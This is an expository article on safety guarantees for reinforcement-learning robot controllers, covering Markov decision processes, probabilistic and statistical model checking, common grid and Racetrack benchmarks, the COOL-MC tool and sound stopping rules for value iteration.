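# Safety guarantees for robot controllers trained by reinforcement learning: model checking, statistical model checking and learning compared on small benchmarks

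## What does a safety guarantee for a learned controller say?

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A training program tries actions in a simulator or on a real machine, receives a number (the reward) for each step, and adjusts the controller to increase the total reward. The product is usually a neural network, a function with thousands of numerical parameters or more, and nobody can tell from the parameters whether it will steer a robot into a wall. Testing helps but cannot rule out such failures. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that these networks can fail under rare conditions, and that errors can accumulate over a long run even when each decision looks sound.

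A safety guarantee is a statement about the controller's behaviour, such as "it crashes in at most 1% of runs", supported by a proof or a statistical argument. Two guarantees with the same number can mean different things. A guarantee may cover a single trained network or every possible controller for the task, and it may hold for the next hundred steps or for all time.

### Decision processes and policies

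The usual model of a robot's task is a Markov decision process (MDP). Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, define it as a finite set of states with one initial state, a finite set of actions, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for each state and available action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. In their smallest example, a robot moves on a grid of three cells by two. When it tries to go east from one of the cells, it moves with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4. The controller chooses the actions, and the probabilities represent everything outside its control, such as people in the way, noisy sensors or faulty hardware.

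A policy is the controller's rule for choosing its next action. In general, a policy can use the whole history of the run and choose randomly among several actions. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same situation. A lookup table and a neural network that takes the current state as input are both memoryless policies. If the controller receives only sensor readings rather than the full state, the model becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which is much harder to analyse.

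Once a policy makes every choice, only chance is left. What remains is the induced Markov chain, a purely random process whose transition probabilities are

$$P_\pi(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s,a,s'),$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ picks action $a$ in state $s$. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, work through a case with four states. Their policy picks "up" in state A with probability 0.3, "up" leads from A to B with probability 0.2, and so the induced chain moves from A to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The probability that a run of the chain ever enters a given set of states is the reachability probability of that set. For safety the set usually holds the crash states.

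### A rover with two routes

In an invented example, a rover must drive from a start to a goal by one of two routes. On the short route, each step takes the rover to the goal with probability 0.90, crashes it with probability 0.02 and leaves it at the start with probability 0.08. The long route passes through a halfway point. Each step from the start takes the rover to the halfway point with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it at the start. Each step from the halfway point takes it to the goal with probability 0.895, crashes it with probability 0.005 and leaves it there with probability 0.1. The requirement is a crash probability of at most 1%.

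Let $x$ be the probability that a rover on the short route ever crashes. It crashes at once with probability 0.02, or it stays put with probability 0.08 and faces the same odds again. So $x = 0.02 + 0.08x$, which gives $x = 0.02/0.92$, about 2.17%, or one run in 46. For the long route, let $y$ be the crash probability from the halfway point. Then $y = 0.005 + 0.1y$, so $y = 0.005/0.9$, about 0.56%, or one run in 180. Let $z$ be the crash probability from the start of the long route. Then $z = 0.9y + 0.1z$, which gives $z = y$, so the first leg takes time but adds no risk. The long route meets the requirement, but the short route's crash probability is about twice the limit.

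The same method works for any finite Markov chain, with one unknown per state. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) notes that the equations have a unique solution only after some preparation, such as finding the states that cannot reach the target. A state that the rover can never leave gives the equation $x = x$, which every number solves, so one has to set its crash probability to zero before solving the rest.

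The rover has more than two possible policies, since it could switch routes after a failed step or choose a route at random. These extra policies do not widen the range of crash probabilities. Kwiatkowska and colleagues recall the standard result that memoryless deterministic policies are enough to attain both the lowest and the highest probability of reaching a target. The rover has exactly two such policies, because it has two actions at the start and one at the halfway point. The lowest crash probability that any policy can achieve, the optimal value, is therefore 0.56%, and the highest is 2.17%.

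### Properties in words

Temporal logic is the standard notation for requirements on whole runs. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, explain its main operators as "next", "eventually", "always" and "until". Model-checking tools write the last three as F, G and U, put a step limit on them where needed, and use ¬ for "not". For the rover they give:

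| Notation | In words | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| F crash | the rover eventually crashes | 2.17% | 0.56% |
| F$^{\leq 2}$ crash | it crashes within two steps | 2.16% | 0.45% |
| G ¬crash | it never crashes | 97.83% | 99.44% |
| ¬crash U goal | it reaches the goal and does not crash before | 97.83% | 99.44% |
| F$^{\leq 2}$ goal | it reaches the goal within two steps | 97.20% | 80.55% |
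| expected steps | average number of steps until the run ends | 1.09 | 2.22 |

"Never crash" is a safety property, meaning that something bad does not happen. "No crash until the goal" is a reach-avoid property, which also requires that something good happens. The two rows agree only because every run of this rover ends at the goal or in a crash. If the rover had an action "wait" that changed nothing, a policy that always waited would be safe but would never reach the goal. Pure safety properties are easy to satisfy in this way, which is why benchmark tasks often pair them with a goal.

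Real specifications combine such properties. Manganaris and colleagues describe an office robot that must visit two offices again and again, never enter the conference room while it is occupied, and visit the break room at least once. Only the conference room requirement is a safety property.

### How training works, and what it optimises

If the designer knows the transition probabilities and the model is small, standard algorithms can compute an optimal policy directly. Reinforcement learning is used when the probabilities are unknown or the model is too large. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes a minimal version of this setting, in which the learning algorithm is given the states and actions but not the probabilities, and has access to a simulator with two functions. "Reset" puts the system back in its initial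 state, and "step" takes an action and returns a randomly drawn next state. The algorithm calls these functions many thousands of times, and after each call it has a current best guess at a good policy. *Model-free* algorithms improve this guess directly from experience. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) divides them into value-based methods, which estimate how much reward each choice will bring and derive the policy from those estimates, and policy optimisation methods, which adjust the parameters of the policy itself.

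What the algorithm maximises is the expected return. For rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ the return is

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The discount keeps the sum finite on endless tasks and favours quick success. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a feel for the size of the effect: at $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17.

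This small preference for speed can decide whether the rover is safe. Suppose the rover receives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing otherwise. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the long route has an expected return of about 0.982 and the short one about 0.977, so perfect training produces the long route, with a crash probability of 0.56%. At $\gamma = 0.98$, the returns are 0.970 and 0.977, so perfect training produces the short route and the rover breaks the 1% limit, even though the algorithm worked as designed. A penalty of 0.4 for each crash would make the long route optimal again, but calculating that figure requires the crash probabilities, which the designer typically does not know in reinforcement learning. High reward is therefore not evidence of safety, and the safety property needs a separate check.

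Two kinds of check are common in the field. Probabilistic model checking numerically computes the probability that a property holds, using the whole reachable model, as the hand calculation above did for four states. Statistical model checking estimates the probability from simulated runs, with a stated error and confidence. When a neural network chooses the actions in those runs, the method is called deep statistical model checking (DSMC). *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) stresses that DSMC treats the network as a black box but still needs an executable formal model of the task.

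### The five parts of a guarantee

The rover's full guarantee is that the policy that always takes the long route (the object), in the MDP with the probabilities above (the model), has at most a 1% probability of ever crashing (the property) when it begins at the start (the starting states). The hand calculation proves this (the kind of certainty). If any of these five parts is left out, the claim becomes ambiguous.

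Whether the claim is true depends on its object. If it is about all policies instead of the long-route policy, it is false, because the short-route policy is among them. Under the definition that Kwiatkowska and colleagues use, an MDP satisfies "the crash probability is at most 1%" only if every policy keeps to the limit, so a model checker would reject the rover's task even though a good policy exists. A claim about all policies is useful when it holds, because it covers any policy that training may produce. For example, no policy for this rover crashes more than 2.2% of the time. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses separate symbols for the probability of satisfying a property within a number of steps under a given policy and for the minimum of that probability over all policies.

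Even a guarantee about "this trained network" can leave unclear which controller it covers. Many training algorithms produce a network that outputs a probability for each action, and the engineer has to decide whether the robot samples from those probabilities or always takes the most likely action. Suppose the rover's network gives the long route 70% and the short route 30%. Always taking the most likely action sends the rover along the long route, with a crash probability of 0.56%. Sampling at each step raises the crash probability to 1.05%, just over the limit, which is reached when the chance of the short route is 27%.

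Gross and Spieker measured a far larger gap on Crazy Climber, a simplified video game in which a player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects. With the same trained network, the probability of ever colliding was 0.0 when the player always took the top action and 1.0 when it sampled its actions. The unbounded time horizon probably explains much of this gap. If sampling leaves even a slight chance of a bad move at every level and the game does not end, a collision will eventually happen.

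A proof cannot show that its model matches the real rover. If the true crash probability on the second leg is 0.01 rather than 0.005, the long route crashes in 1.11% of runs, and the guarantee is false for the real rover even though the algebra is correct. If the chance of standing still is unchanged, the guarantee holds as long as that crash probability is at most 0.009. Marzari and colleagues observe that most verification methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics. They leave open whether guarantees should apply to the policy, to the policy together with its environment, or to a whole set of possible environments.

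Time is the easiest part of the property to overlook. The 0.56% crash probability is for one trip. A rover that starts again after each arrival crashes within two trips with probability 1.11%, which already breaks the limit. After 125 trips it is more likely than not to have crashed, and over unlimited time a crash is certain. None of this contradicts the guarantee for a single trip. Gross and Spieker use a bounded property in their Avoidance task, where an agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles. The trained policy collides within 100 steps with probability 0.84. A property can also concern an expected value, such as the number of steps, instead of a probability. "The average run takes at most two steps" is false for the long route and true for the short one, so the step limit and the crash limit favour different routes.

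Somebody has to choose the 1% figure. Established engineering uses safety integrity levels, which set acceptable probabilities or rates of failure and underlie technical standards for safety-critical systems (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025, *Probabilistic Model Checking*).

Changing the starting state happens not to affect the long-route policy's risk, which is also 0.56% from the halfway point. The policy that chooses the short route fails when the rover begins at the original starting point, with a risk of 2.17%, but passes when it begins at the halfway point, where it has only one way to go. Tests that always began at the halfway point would never reveal the problem.

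Safety guarantees offer different kinds of certainty, which are easy to confuse. The hand calculation proves that the statement is true, given the model. An estimate from simulated runs comes with a confidence level. At a level of 95%, the procedure would produce a correct statement at least 95 times in 100 over many repetitions, but any particular statement is either right or wrong. An average over training runs is weaker still for the person who has to use the robot, because it can be within the limit even when some of the trained policies are not. Suppose eight out of ten training runs end with the long route and two with the short route. The average crash probability over the ten resulting policies is 0.88%, which is within the limit, but two of the ten rovers have a crash probability of twice the limit.

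### Three claims that sound alike

"The trained policy is safe" is a claim about one policy, which can be settled by analysing the Markov chain it induces. "The task has a safe policy" is a claim about the optimal value, which can be established without a trained network. "Training will find a safe policy" is a claim about an algorithm whose output varies between runs. A safe trained policy proves that the task has a safe policy, but the converse does not hold. For example, the rover's optimal value is 0.56% regardless of what its network has learned.

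Gross and Spieker's figures for Freeway show the difference in practice. In this simplified video game a chicken tries to cross a busy road. Their trained policy gets across with probability 0.7, while their analysis of the whole environment, without the policy, gives 1.0. A perfect policy exists and training did not find it. (The average reward near the end of training was 0.78, and since each crossing earns exactly 1, that average was in effect an estimate of the success rate, and a somewhat flattering one.)

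For Avoidance the whole-environment figure is also 1.0, but there it is the probability of a collision under the worst policy, so it doesn't show whether a safe policy exists. The minimum over all policies is needed to tell whether the trained policy's 0.84 is due to poor training or to a task where no policy could do much better.

The claim about training is the hardest to support. Its natural form is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, under which the policy is close to optimal with high probability after a number of samples computable in advance. Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm can provide this guarantee for safety properties over unlimited time if the transition probabilities are completely unknown.

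A variant of the rover example shows why. The rover chooses between two loops to drive around forever. One has no risk of a crash, and the other has a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash on each lap, so a rover on it eventually crashes with probability 1. But no number of simulated laps fixed in advance can reliably tell the loops apart, because the crash probability could always be smaller.

The difficulty disappears if the property covers only the next 100 laps, because the wrong choice then lowers the probability of satisfying it by at most one in ten million. This agrees with *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021), which shows that PAC guarantees are possible exactly for those temporal-logic goals that can be decided in a finite number of steps.

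Knowing the smallest transition probability in the model also helps, because it limits how small a hidden risk can be. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) build on this with an algorithm that guesses ever smaller values for that probability. They prove that, with probability 1, the algorithm produces only optimal policies from some stage onward. That stage depends on quantities the user does not know, so the user cannot tell from the proof whether the algorithm has reached it.

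## What do the drone, grid, refuelling and Racetrack benchmarks test?

Comparing methods for checking a controller requires tasks with a known right answer. Researchers in this field mostly use small grid worlds, in which a robot moves from cell to cell and a text file lists the probability of every possible outcome. The robot may be called a drone or a rover, but the model contains only a few whole numbers, such as coordinates, a fuel level or a speed. The tasks are difficult because an obstacle is out of sight, a battery runs down, or a car needs ten cells to stop.

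### Drone and refuel

*Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020) adapted two common planning tasks, drone and refuel, for Storm, an open-source probabilistic model checker.

The drone task mainly tests how a policy handles hidden state. The drone has to reach a target cell without hitting an obstacle that moves at random, and it can sense the obstacle only within a given radius. A state consists of the drone's cell and the obstacle's cell. When the obstacle is out of range, the drone has to act on where it last sensed the obstacle and how far the obstacle may have moved since. The measure is the highest probability of reaching the target safely that any policy can achieve from its observations alone.

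Instance names such as drone-4-1 appear to combine the grid size with the viewing radius. Drone-4-1 and drone-4-2 both have 1,226 states, but the larger radius raises the number of distinct observations from 384 to 761. The 4 seems to be the highest coordinate, counted from 0, so the grid has five cells on each side. On that grid, the drone and the obstacle can occupy different cells in 25 × 24 = 600 ways. If the drone has four moves in each of those states, and the other 626 states have only one action (presumably for the obstacle's turn, the start or the end of a run), the total is 4 × 600 + 626 = 3,026 state-action pairs, which matches the published number. The same formula gives the published figures for the next larger grid.

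In refuel, the state is a rover's position and its remaining energy. The rover has to reach a target past fixed obstacles. Its movement is uncertain, it cannot observe its own position, and every move uses energy, which it can replenish only at recharging stations. The number in refuel-06 appears to be the grid size. That instance has 208 states, and refuel-08 has 470. Limited energy makes mistakes irreversible well before the failure itself. A rover that goes one cell too far from the last station may still have several moves left, but none of them can prevent the failure.

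### Six tasks on a grid

*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) used six tasks with a stricter requirement. The robot must reach its goal with probability 1 and enter a bad state with probability 0. Whether it can do so depends on which transitions are possible, not how likely they are.

Obstacle is the smallest of the six. The robot has to find the exit of a grid that contains traps, without knowing exactly where it starts. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) describes the 8-by-8 version in enough detail to rebuild it. That version has four possible starting cells and five inescapable traps. The robot can go left, right, up or down, and it moves one cell or two, depending on a slip with probability 0.1. It observes only whether its cell is ordinary, a trap or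 the exit.

The 6-by-6 version has only 37 states, one for each cell and one more, probably for the start. The task is harder than this small number suggests because the 30 cells other than the five traps and the exit look the same to the robot. A program that tracks every cell where the robot might be has to distinguish up to 2³⁰ (about 1.1 billion) sets of cells, which matches the number Junges and colleagues report.

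The family has its own version of refuel, in which a rover travels from one corner of the grid to the other around an obstacle on the diagonal. The rover receives noisy readings of its position and battery. This version's name has two numbers, so Refuel(6,8) means a grid of size 6 and a battery capacity of 8.

Other robots move about in the next three tasks:

- In avoid, the robot crosses the grid while others patrol fixed routes at uncertain speeds, and it fails if one of them catches it. It has only partial information about their positions, but it can exploit the fact that the routes are fixed.
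- In evade, a faster robot pursues it on the way to an exit. It sees only a limited distance but may give up a move to scan the whole grid, and one safe area is closed to the pursuer.
- In intercept, it has to catch another robot before that robot leaves by one of two exits. Besides its immediate surroundings it observes a corridor in the middle of the grid.

A POMDP has only one decision-maker, so the pursuer in the evade benchmark moves according to fixed probabilities. A policy that is safe against this pursuer may fail against one that adapts.

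Rocks tests information gathering. The grid contains two rocks, each either valuable or dangerous, and the robot can find out which only by sampling a rock from a neighbouring cell. It then has to bring a valuable rock to a drop-off zone without picking up a dangerous one.

| Instance | Numbers in the name | States | Distinct observations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drone-4-1 | highest coordinate, view radius | 1,226 | 384 | Bork and colleagues |
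| refuel-06 | grid size | 208 | 50 | Bork and colleagues |
| Refuel(6,8) | grid size, battery capacity | 270 | 36 | Junges and colleagues |
| Obstacle(6) | grid size | 37 | 4 | Junges and colleagues |
| Rocks(4) | grid size | 331 | 65 | Junges and colleagues |
| Avoid(6,3) | grid size, view radius | 5,976 | 3,300 | Junges and colleagues |
| Evade(6,2) | grid size, view radius | 4,232 | 2,202 | Junges and colleagues |
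| Intercept(7,1) | grid size, view radius | 4,705 | 2,002 | Junges and colleagues |

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) added rewards to the six tasks to use them as learning environments. In refuel and evade, the robot earns 10 on arrival and nothing otherwise. In rocks, it earns 10 for collecting a valuable rock and 10 for delivering it, and loses 10 for a dangerous one. In avoid, intercept and obstacle, it earns 1,000 for success, loses 1,000 for failure and loses 1 for each step.

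These rewards are sparse, so most actions earn no informative reward. In evade, a robot that acts at random reaches the exit in about 1% of runs, so training may take a hundred runs to produce the first reward. Evade also has the longest horizon of the six, with runs of up to 350 steps, compared with 100 for the others.

### Racetrack

In Racetrack, the controller observes the full state, and the difficulty comes from the car's momentum. *Details of the Racetrack Jani Model appearing in "Deep Statistical Model Checking"*, by Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, defines the version that a group at Saarland University uses. A car on a grid has a position $(x, y)$ and a velocity $(d_x, d_y)$, all whole numbers. At each step the controller picks one of nine accelerations, changing each velocity component by −1, 0 or 1, and the car then moves by its new velocity. In the noisy variant, the acceleration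 takes effect only with probability $p$, and otherwise the velocity stays the same. The car fails if it leaves the grid or its path crosses a wall.

Suppose the car drives straight at a wall at speed 5, in a corridor too narrow for steering. If it brakes successfully at every step, it moves 4, 3, 2 and 1 cells before it stops, 10 in all. With nine free cells ahead, a crash is certain. With ten, the car avoids a crash only if all five braking actions succeed, which has probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, at $p = 0.9$. The controller's mistake was letting the car reach that speed earlier. A check of single decisions would find nothing wrong with the last ones, because by then the controller is braking as hard as it can.

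A fast car jumps several cells in one step, so the model also checks for crashes along the way. It interpolates points between the old and new positions and rounds each to the nearest cell. A car that moves from (0, 0) with velocity (1, 3) passes through (0, 1) and (1, 2) on its way to (1, 3), and crashes if either is a wall. The older rule set the number of points by the horizontal speed alone, which gives only one point in this case, so the car would have jumped over the wall. Gros and colleagues changed the rule to use the larger of the two speeds. A crash probability computed under the older rule therefore describes a slightly different game, even on the same map.

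### How fast the models grow

Suppose a rover moves on an $N$-by-$N$ grid with $E$ fuel levels and $k$ moving obstacles, each of which can be in any cell. The number of combinations is

$$N^2 \cdot E \cdot (N^2)^k .$$

| | No moving obstacle | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N = 6$, $E = 8$ | 288 | 10,368 | 373,248 |
| $N = 12$, $E = 16$ | 2,304 | 331,776 | 47,775,744 |
| Growth | 8-fold | 32-fold | 128-fold |

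Doubling the fuel capacity only doubles the number of states, but fuel capacity tends to grow with the grid because larger grids have longer routes. Adding an obstacle has a much larger effect because it multiplies the number of states by the number of cells. This exponential growth with the number of variables is the state explosion that limits exhaustive methods.

Some combinations of position and battery level never occur. Refuel(6,8) has 270 states rather than 288, perhaps because a rover with a full battery cannot be far from every station. But published counts may not all follow the same convention. Carr and colleagues listed 641, 1,201 and 4,609 states in 2025 for Refuel(8,10), Refuel(10,12) and Refuel(16,18). Each is exactly $N^2 E + 1$, which looks more like a product than a count of reachable states.

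### Model files and reference values

Nobody writes out thousands of states by hand. In the language of PRISM, another widely used model checker, a model consists of variables and guarded commands, for example:

```
[east] c<10 -> 0.9:(c'=c+1) + 0.1:(c'=c);
```

This command makes the action "east" available while the column number `c` is below 10. The action increases `c` by one with probability 0.9 and leaves it unchanged with probability 0.1. A 10-by-10 robot model on the PRISM website needs one such command for each direction. Its robot moves in the intended direction with probability $1-p$ and in each of the other three directions with probability $p/3$. For drone and refuel, Bork and colleagues used an extension of the language that can also specify what the controller observes.

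JANI is an exchange format that lets different tools read the same model. Hahn, Hartmanns and colleagues write in *The 2019 Comparison of Tools for the Analysis of Quantitative Formal Models* that people can read JANI but cannot easily write it, so most JANI files are translations from other languages. A JANI model can consist of several automata that exchange information. Racetrack has one for the car and another that checks the car's path and returns "valid", "crash" or "goal". The map is a fixed array and is the only part of the model that differs between tracks.

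Hahn and colleagues also describe the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a public collection that stores each model in its original language and in JANI. It covers much more than robotics, including fault trees, Petri nets and probabilistic programs. Nine tools competed on models from the set in 2019. The competition did not include POMDPs, so it left out tasks like drone and the grid family.

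If the model is small enough, a model checker can use the model file alone to compute the optimal value of a fully observable task such as Racetrack, or the crash probability of a particular trained network. An estimate from simulated runs can then be compared with the true value, a comparison that is not possible for a physical robot.

Hidden state weakens this advantage. In refuel-06, a rover that could see the full state would arrive with probability 0.98 at best. For a rover limited to its observations, Bork and colleagues computed a best value of 0.67. For drone-4-1, they could only show that the best value lies between 0.84 and 0.96.

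The model file can also serve as the training simulator, as it did when Carr and colleagues connected Storm to a reinforcement learning library. Training and verification then use the same probabilities. This makes methods easier to compare, but it leaves out the mismatch between model and world that makes a guarantee for a real robot doubtful.

The benchmarks also omit many other features of real robots. The models advance in whole cells and whole steps, although position and time are continuous for a real drone. In the drone task, the obstacle is visible whenever it is in range, while a real camera can miss an object right in front of it. Actions take effect within their own step, so no controller has to cope with delay. Contact at most ends the run, and no task requires a robot to push, grip or slide along a surface. The noise is also simplified. In Racetrack, each acceleration fails independently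 of the last, but on an icy road one failure makes the next more likely.

### Different tasks under one name

Bork and colleagues mention that their grid tasks vary across the literature. The variation is clearest in refuel. No policy for refuel-06 can arrive with a probability above 0.67, yet Junges and colleagues found a policy for Refuel(6,8) that arrives with probability 1. A success rate of 67% is therefore the best possible for refuel-06 but poor for Refuel(6,8), although both are refuelling tasks of size 6. Rocks also varies: the version that Bork and colleagues use has noisy sensing and aims to minimise the expected cost, whereas the later version has noise-free sensing and requires certain success.

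Labels are not always reliable either. Junges and colleagues give the 331-state version of rocks a grid size of 4, while Carr and colleagues (2022) give it 6. The latter also list a grid size of 100 for the 5,976-state version of avoid, which is probably a slip, since the same model had size 6 before. Models with the same name may also be unrelated. For example, a drone exercise on the PRISM website is about wind whose probabilities are known only to lie in intervals. The number of states is a better clue to a model's identity than its name, but it is not proof.

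The reward and the episode limit can change what counts as a good policy, even when the model is the same. Refuel ends without a penalty when the battery is empty, so a rover that runs out of power scores 0, the same as one that waits safely until time runs out. Carr and colleagues found that with very short episodes, training without safety restrictions produced a rover that risked emptying its battery and scored better than a safe one, which had no time to recharge and arrive. Longer episodes removed this advantage. Evade had a limit of 350 steps in 2022, but the 2025 experiments stopped every task at 100, so a slow, careful policy that succeeded under the older limit could fail under the newer one.

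Carr and colleagues rescaled all rewards to a range from 0 to 1, which makes the tasks look more comparable than they are. A robot that achieves nothing gets a different score in avoid, rocks and refuel. In avoid, their training sometimes ended with a robot that hid in a corner for all 100 steps, and its reward of −100 becomes a score of 0.45. A robot that never touches a rock scores 0.33 in rocks, and a rover that never arrives scores 0 in refuel.

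Each point on their learning curves also averages only ten evaluation runs, before smoothing. A policy that crashes in 5% of runs will complete ten runs without crashing about 60% of the time.

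## What can exhaustive model checking prove about a trained policy?

A model checker can use a benchmark's model file and a trained network to compute the probability of a crash in the model when the network chooses the actions. The result is exact apart from numerical error. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool of the same name that connects the model checker Storm to standard reinforcement learning software for this purpose. COOL-MC builds the Markov chain that the network induces, and Storm solves it.

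### Building the chain

COOL-MC begins at the task's initial state. It passes the state to the network, reads off the chosen action, and looks up in the model which states can follow that action and with what probabilities. It then does the same for each new state until no new ones appear, ignoring the actions the network did not choose.

Frozen Lake, a common teaching task, is small enough to follow by hand. An agent crosses a 4-by-4 grid of slippery ice, with cells numbered 0 to 15 row by row from the top left. It starts in cell 0 and has to reach a frisbee in cell 15 without falling into the holes at 5, 7, 11 and 12. Each move goes in the intended direction or one of the two perpendicular directions, each with probability 1/3. Suppose the network picks "left" in cell 0. Left and up both lead off the grid, so the agent stays put with probability 2/3 and slides down to cell 4 with probability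 1/3. COOL-MC adds cell 4 to the chain and queries the network there. It adds cell 1 only if some later action can lead to it.

The finished chain for the network that Gross and colleagues trained had 14 states and 34 transitions, while the full MDP had 17 states and 152 transitions. An agent controlled by this network ends up in the water with probability 0.18.

The saving depends on the task. In a taxi task with limited fuel, the trained policy reached only 252 of 8,576 states. In a collision task with one agent and two obstacles on a 10-by-10 grid, the chain had exactly 1,000,000 states, the number of ways to place three objects in 100 cells, so the policy apparently reached every combination. The full MDP had only slightly more states, 1,077,628, so most of the saving was in transitions, which fell from 119 million to 29 million. This reduction let Storm solve the chain on a laptop with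 8 GB of memory, where it ran out of space on the full MDP.

COOL-MC uses the network only as a function from states to actions and does not inspect its weights, so the architecture does not otherwise matter. A larger network takes longer to evaluate but does not add states to the model. The network must choose from a finite set of actions based only on the current state. A recurrent policy, which carries memory from step to step, needs a different construction.

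The proof also covers the code around the network. If the network picks an action that is unavailable in the current state, COOL-MC substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order, so a robot that handles this case differently is running a different policy from the one verified. The tool lets the user train in one environment and verify in another, without assuming a formal relation between them. If they differ, the result holds for the environment in the model file.

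Storm's solution contains a value for each state in the chain. In Frozen Lake, for example, the agent's chance of reaching the frisbee drops to 0.76 once it slips into cell 10. The solution has no values for states outside the chain, so the guarantee does not apply if somebody moves the robot to a cell that the policy never reaches from its usual start. An engineer who wants to cover several starting cells has to build the chain from all of them.

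### Why the usual stopping rule is unsound

The induced chain gives one linear equation per state, as the two-route rover did. Elimination works for small chains, but model checkers mostly use value iteration. This algorithm gives each target state the value 1 and every other state the value 0. In each round, it replaces the value of every non-target state with the weighted average of its successors' values:

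$$v_{k+1}(s) = \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s,s')\, v_k(s').$$

After $k$ rounds, $v_k(s)$ is the probability of reaching the target from $s$ within $k$ steps. For a full MDP, the algorithm also takes the maximum or minimum over the available actions in each round.

A property with a step limit needs a fixed number of rounds, but an unbounded property has no last round, so the tool needs a rule for when to stop. The usual rule is to stop once no value changes in a round by more than a small threshold, typically one millionth. As Hartmanns and Kaminski explain in *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019), this threshold has, in general, no formal relation to the remaining error.

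Suppose a robot keeps trying to dock. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.0005, breaks the robot with probability 0.0005, and otherwise changes nothing. Success and breakage are equally likely, so the true probability of breaking is 0.5. Value iteration gives

$$v_k = 0.5\,(1 - 0.999^k).$$

Each change is 0.1% smaller than the one before. After about 6,200 rounds the change falls below one millionth, and the algorithm stops at 0.499. The error is about 0.001, a thousand times the threshold, because the remaining changes would have added up to that much.

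Slower loops make the error much larger. If the robot stays put with probability 0.999999 and the two outcomes share the rest equally, the first change is only 0.0000005, so the algorithm stops after one round and reports that as the breakage probability. Many tools divide the change by the current value instead, which helps, but here they would still stop at about 0.25, half the true value.

Value iteration approaches the probability of a crash from below, so its error also makes the robot look safer than it is. In the first docking example, the check would report that the robot meets a requirement of at most 49.95% breakages when it does not.

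Most benchmark models do not behave like this, which is probably why the flaw lasted so long. Popular model checkers had no sound stopping rule for value iteration until about a decade ago, according to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024). When Hartmanns and Kaminski ran plain value iteration on models from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, some of its answers were wrong.

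### Two sound replacements

Interval iteration adds a second calculation that uses the same update but starts at 1 for every state that can reach the target. The true value always lies between the two results, so the algorithm can stop when they are close enough. In the docking example, the upper value after $k$ rounds is $0.5\,(1 + 0.999^k)$ and the gap is $0.999^k$. Guaranteeing an error of at most one millionth takes about 13,100 rounds, roughly twice as many as the unsound rule used.

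The upper values can get stuck above the true probabilities. In a chain, fixing the states that cannot reach the target at 0 is enough to prevent this. An MDP has a further problem when maximising the probability. If a rover can shuttle forever between two cells, and both start with an upper value of 1, each cell's update copies the other's value and both stay at 1. The tool must first detect such groups of states, called end components, and merge each into a single state.

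Optimistic value iteration avoids most of the work of the second calculation. It runs plain value iteration until the changes are small, then guesses an upper value for each state by adding a small margin $\varepsilon$. One more update tests the guess. If no value rises, the guess is a proven upper bound. In the docking example, each update moves values toward 0.5, so the first guess, at about 0.499, rises and fails the test. The algorithm then returns to plain iteration with a stricter threshold. A guess succeeds only when the lower value is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value.

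Hartmanns and Kaminski tested the method on 94 benchmark problems. It usually took less than 50% longer than plain value iteration, and its answers were correct wherever a reference value was available. They cannot prove that it always terminates, although it did on all of them.

Chatterjee, JafariRaviz and colleagues (2025), in *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the number of updates all these methods need can grow exponentially with the number of states. The choice of variant made little difference on 305 of their 474 examples, where all the variants either finished within a tenth of a second or came within 10% of each other. Their own method, which guesses the values of some states and then verifies the guesses, was the fastest on 86 examples, by 27% or more on average.

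Sound iteration does not rule out rounding errors or bugs in the tool. Computing with exact fractions removes the rounding errors, but it is slow and only practical for smaller models. The tool's method and precision matter when a result is close to its limit. Hartmanns and Kaminski noted in 2019 that several model checkers still used the unsound rule by default.

### Greedy and sampled execution

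When a network outputs a probability for each action, the 2022 version of COOL-MC always takes the most likely one (greedy execution). Gross and Spieker later extended it to robots that sample. Their version follows every action with a probability above zero and weights the transitions accordingly. They compared both with an analysis of the full MDP:

| Task and property | Greedy | Sampled | Full MDP |
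|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, reaches the other side | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) | 1.0 (496 states, 0.06 s) |
| Crazy Climber, ever collides | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 0.4 s) |
| Avoidance, collides within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) | 1.0 (15,625 states, 2.0 s) |

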